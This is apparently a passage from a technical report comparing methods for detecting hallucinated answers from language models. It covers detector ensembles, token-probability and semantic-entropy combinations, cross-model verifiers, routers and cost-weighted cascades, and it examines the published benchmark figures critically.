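uqlm fits the weights to graded answers in one of two ways. It can look for the weights with the highest AUROC and then choose a threshold, or it can search for the weights and threshold together, for example to maximize F1. On each of their six benchmarks, Bouchard and Chauhan fitted the settings on 800 answers and tested them on the other 200, using the five-part rotation described earlier. These are the F1 scores on Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers, from the joint search:

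| Benchmark | Best single detector | Ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 | +0.04 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.49 | −0.04 |

Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that the ensemble typically outperforms its components. It did outperform most of them, but on average it did no better than the best one. This comparison slightly disadvantages the ensemble, because the best detector in each row could be identified only after seeing the results. Still, an NLI-based comparison of resampled answers came first on all six benchmarks, so an operator could have come close to the best result by choosing that type of detector and fitting only a threshold.

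An ensemble can reproduce its best detector by giving it a weight of 1 and the rest 0, so with a thorough search it can't do worse than that detector on the answers used for fitting. Its losses on PopQA probably come from weights overfitted to those answers. Fitting the weights by logistic regression did worse than most of the single detectors.

The Gemini ensemble also used token probabilities, so it was not a black-box detector. Token probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5, so its ensemble used only text. The results were similar.

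### Adding token probabilities

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) added token log-probabilities to semantic entropy in *From Tokens to Semantics*, partly to catch errors the model repeats across answers. They call both signals black-box because some APIs return log-probabilities with the text. Under this report's definition, only semantic entropy is black-box, so the combinations are gray-box.

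The tests covered GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, usually with ten samples per question. The share of hallucinations whose samples all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. The 99% figure may partly reflect the clustering method, which used the cosine similarity of embeddings. Summaries that differ in one name or amount can easily score above a cutoff of 0.90.

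In these single-cluster cases, the token-probability score TopK had a higher median for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations scored below the median correct answer, compared with about 50% expected from an uninformative score.

Pawar and colleagues compared several ways to combine the signals. CoCoA multiplies the improbability of the answer by its average difference in meaning from the samples, and needs labels only for its threshold. Gated uses semantic entropy when the samples form several clusters and a trained classifier on token features when they form only one. Stacked gives both kinds of feature to a classifier for every answer. The table shows the average AUROC over the seven datasets for one version of each method.

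| Method | Evidence | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Text | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Von Neumann entropy | Text | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| TopK | Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| CoCoA | Both | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Gated | Both, with training labels | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Stacked | Both, with training labels | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Stacked gained 0.04 over token probabilities alone on GPT-4.1-mini but nothing on GPT-5.4. Von Neumann entropy, which measures the spread of the samples from their graded similarities instead of sorting them into clusters, improved on semantic entropy for both models using only their text output.

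Some version of Stacked came first or tied for first in 11 of the 26 usable pairs of model and dataset, and came within 0.05 of the leader in 20. Stacked had more chances to lead than TopK because it had three versions and TopK had one. The datasets contained only 30 to 200 labelled answers each, and on every one the leader's confidence interval overlapped at least one competitor's.

Gated's published algorithm returns an entropy for some answers and a probability for others, without putting them on a common scale. An answer on which nine of ten samples agree has an entropy of 0.33, so it ranks below a unanimous answer to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.4. This may be one reason Gated's AUROC fell to 0.41 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries. Using labelled answers to convert both scores to probabilities before combining them would avoid the mismatch.

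The methods that use token probabilities also depend on what the provider returns, and in these tests GPT-5.4 gave only one candidate per token.

### The ceiling on resampling, and a second model

Someone who can see only a model's text can add a second model instead. Xue and colleagues first asked how much resampling could improve without a second model. They drew ten samples per question and had an NLI model estimate how far each sample entails every other. This gives a 10 × 10 table, and semantic entropy and similar scores are different formulas applied to it. To estimate the best that any formula could do, they trained a small neural network on tables from labelled answers. In each test on SQuAD (questions about a passage) and TriviaQA, the best existing formula came close to the network's AUROC.

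That ceiling is an estimate, because a different network might have learned more. It also applies only to what the NLI model records about the samples. A judge that reads the samples themselves could detect an impossible date that the table doesn't show.

Xue and colleagues then drew ten answers from a second model, the verifier, and combined two distances:

score = (1 − λ) *D*_self + λ *D*_cross

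*D*_self is one minus the average entailment among the first model's samples, and *D*_cross is one minus the average entailment between those samples and the verifier's. The weighted average of the two came close to a higher ceiling that the researchers estimated from both sets of comparisons. Even a verifier weaker than the first model could help. SAC3 adds a similar cross-model check to its rewordings.

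To save calls, they also built a cascade. It accepts answers with a low *D*_self, flags those with a high *D*_self, and sends only the rest to the verifier, using *D*_cross to decide whether to flag them. The table shows how many questions had to go to the strongest verifier, Llama-3-70B, to keep a given share of the largest AUROC gain, averaged over the models under test.

| Dataset | Largest gain | Share sent to keep 70% of it | To keep 90% | To keep 95% |
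|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 83% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 65% | 72% |

Xue and colleagues describe the added computation as very low, but keeping nearly all the gain means skipping only 13.5% to 28% of the verifier calls. They estimate the verifier's computation, relative to the original resampling, as the share of questions sent to it times the ratio of its size to the original model's. Sending 40% of a 13-billion-parameter model's questions to a 70-billion-parameter verifier therefore adds about 2.2 times the computation of the original resampling. They did not test whether a single judge call could replace the verifier's ten answers.

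Consistent errors may explain why the cascade has to send so many questions to the second model. The first stage passes these errors because their *D*_self is low, although a second model is most useful for them. In Wang's study of financial questions, passing every unanimous answer from Qwen3-8B would have let through 63% of its errors. Gated instead rechecks the unanimous answers. That makes more sense for a model that repeats its errors, but 83% of Qwen3-8B's answers were unanimous, so such a cascade would save few calls.

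### Choosing the detector in advance

The router in *HalluScan* chooses a detector before running any of them. A classifier predicts the risk of hallucination from features such as answer length and question complexity. In the benchmark, the router sent the 40% of answers with the lowest predicted risk to the NLI detector, the next 25% to self-consistency and the remaining 35% to self-evaluation, which was the best single detector.

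*HalluScan* counts no extra model calls for NLI and five for each of the others. The average is 0.6 × 5 = 3 calls instead of five, which makes the router about 1.7 times cheaper than using self-evaluation throughout. The estimated AUROC is 0.634, compared with 0.688 for self-evaluation, and it matches the average of the three detectors' separate results:

0.40 × 0.584 + 0.25 × 0.638 + 0.35 × 0.688 = 0.634

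Nobody measured the router's AUROC end to end, and averaging the detectors' AUROCs doesn't give it. AUROC also compares answers sent to different detectors, so the scores need a common scale. In the benchmark, 74% of NLI scores were above 0.9, while most self-consistency scores were between 0.1 and 0.3. If the raw scores were ranked together, many of the answers with the lowest predicted risk would look the most suspicious. *HalluScan* calls its estimate an upper bound, but a router that added the predicted risk to the scores could exceed it, because hallucination rates differed so much between the question sets. The classifier was trained on the benchmark's own results, so its performance on new questions is unknown.

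The saving is also doubtful, because a model should need only one call to rate its own answer, not five. If so, the router averages 0.25 × 5 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.6 calls per answer, while self-evaluation on every answer would take one call and be more accurate.

### A cascade on 1,000 answers

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination. A small classifier on the operator's own hardware scores all 1,000 for $0.30, and a judge costs $0.0058 per answer, as in the previous section. The cascade has thresholds at 0.2 and 0.8.

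| Classifier's score | Hallucinated | Correct | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 80 | 20 | Flag |
| From 0.2 up to 0.8 | 100 | 300 | Ask the judge |
| Below 0.2 | 20 | 480 | Pass |

The judge checks 400 answers. Suppose it catches 80 of the 100 hallucinations among them and wrongly flags 30 of the 300 correct answers. Suppose also that it would have caught 90 of the 100 hallucinations in the other 600 answers and wrongly flagged 20 of the 500 correct ones.

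| | Judge on every answer | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calls | 1,000 | 400 |
| Total cost | $5.80 | $2.62 |
| Hallucinations caught | 170 | 160 |
| False alarms | 50 | 50 |

The first stage passes 20 hallucinations and flags 20 correct answers, and the judge cannot correct these 40 errors. Even a perfect judge could not raise the cascade's recall above 90%.

The cascade saves $3.18 but misses ten more hallucinations. At $5 a miss, those cost $50, so this operator should send everything to the judge. A cascade makes more sense when the second stage is expensive. If the second stage is a person who charges $1 per answer and makes no mistakes, checking 400 answers instead of 1,000 saves $600. The first stage's errors on the other 600 answers cost $120, at $5 per miss and $1 per false alarm.

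The order of the stages also matters. At the prices in the previous section, five resamples cost about six times as much as a judge call, so resampling is a poor first stage when the source is long. A yes-or-no judge can't easily go first either, because it gives no intermediate scores to show which answers should go on to the next stage.

### More settings, more labels

Fitting more settings on the same answers gives chance more room to make a combination look good. Xue and colleagues prove a bound that shows how this affects the number of labels. If an operator tries *T*₁ values for one threshold and *T*₂ for another, then with high probability the measured recall and false alarm rate are within

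ε = √[(ln *T*₁ + ln *T*₂) / *n*]

of their true values for every combination, where *n* is the number of hallucinated or correct labelled answers, whichever is smaller. With 20 values for each threshold, an ε of 5 percentage points takes about 2,400 answers of each kind. A single threshold with 20 values would need half as many for the same ε.

The bound covers the worst case, and far fewer labels can work in practice. Xue and colleagues chose their thresholds on 400 questions, and the thresholds worked nearly as well on other questions from the same dataset. They did not test the thresholds on another dataset, and Pawar and colleagues didn't test their trained combinations on unfamiliar datasets either.

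The later stages of a cascade have fewer usable labels. Only half the hallucinations in the example reach the judge, so a calibration set with 100 hallucinations has about 50 for measuring the judge's recall. At a recall of 80%, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, compared with 8 if all 100 reached the judge.

Each added component also creates more situations in which the combination needs retuning. A new embedding model changes the scale of the cosine score, which changes that score's influence on a weighted average even if the weights stay the same. A cascade can need retuning when the rate of hallucinations changes, even if the scores don't. If hallucinations fell from 20% to 2.5% of answers in the example, the share of the classifier's immediate flags that were correct would drop from 80% to 29%, and the judge wouldn't catch the errors because it doesn't review those flags.

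An operator with few labelled examples can fit fewer parameters by putting the detectors' scores on a common scale, weighting them equally and tuning only the final threshold. The labelled examples used to tune the threshold should be separate from any used to set the scale, or the measured error rates will be too low.
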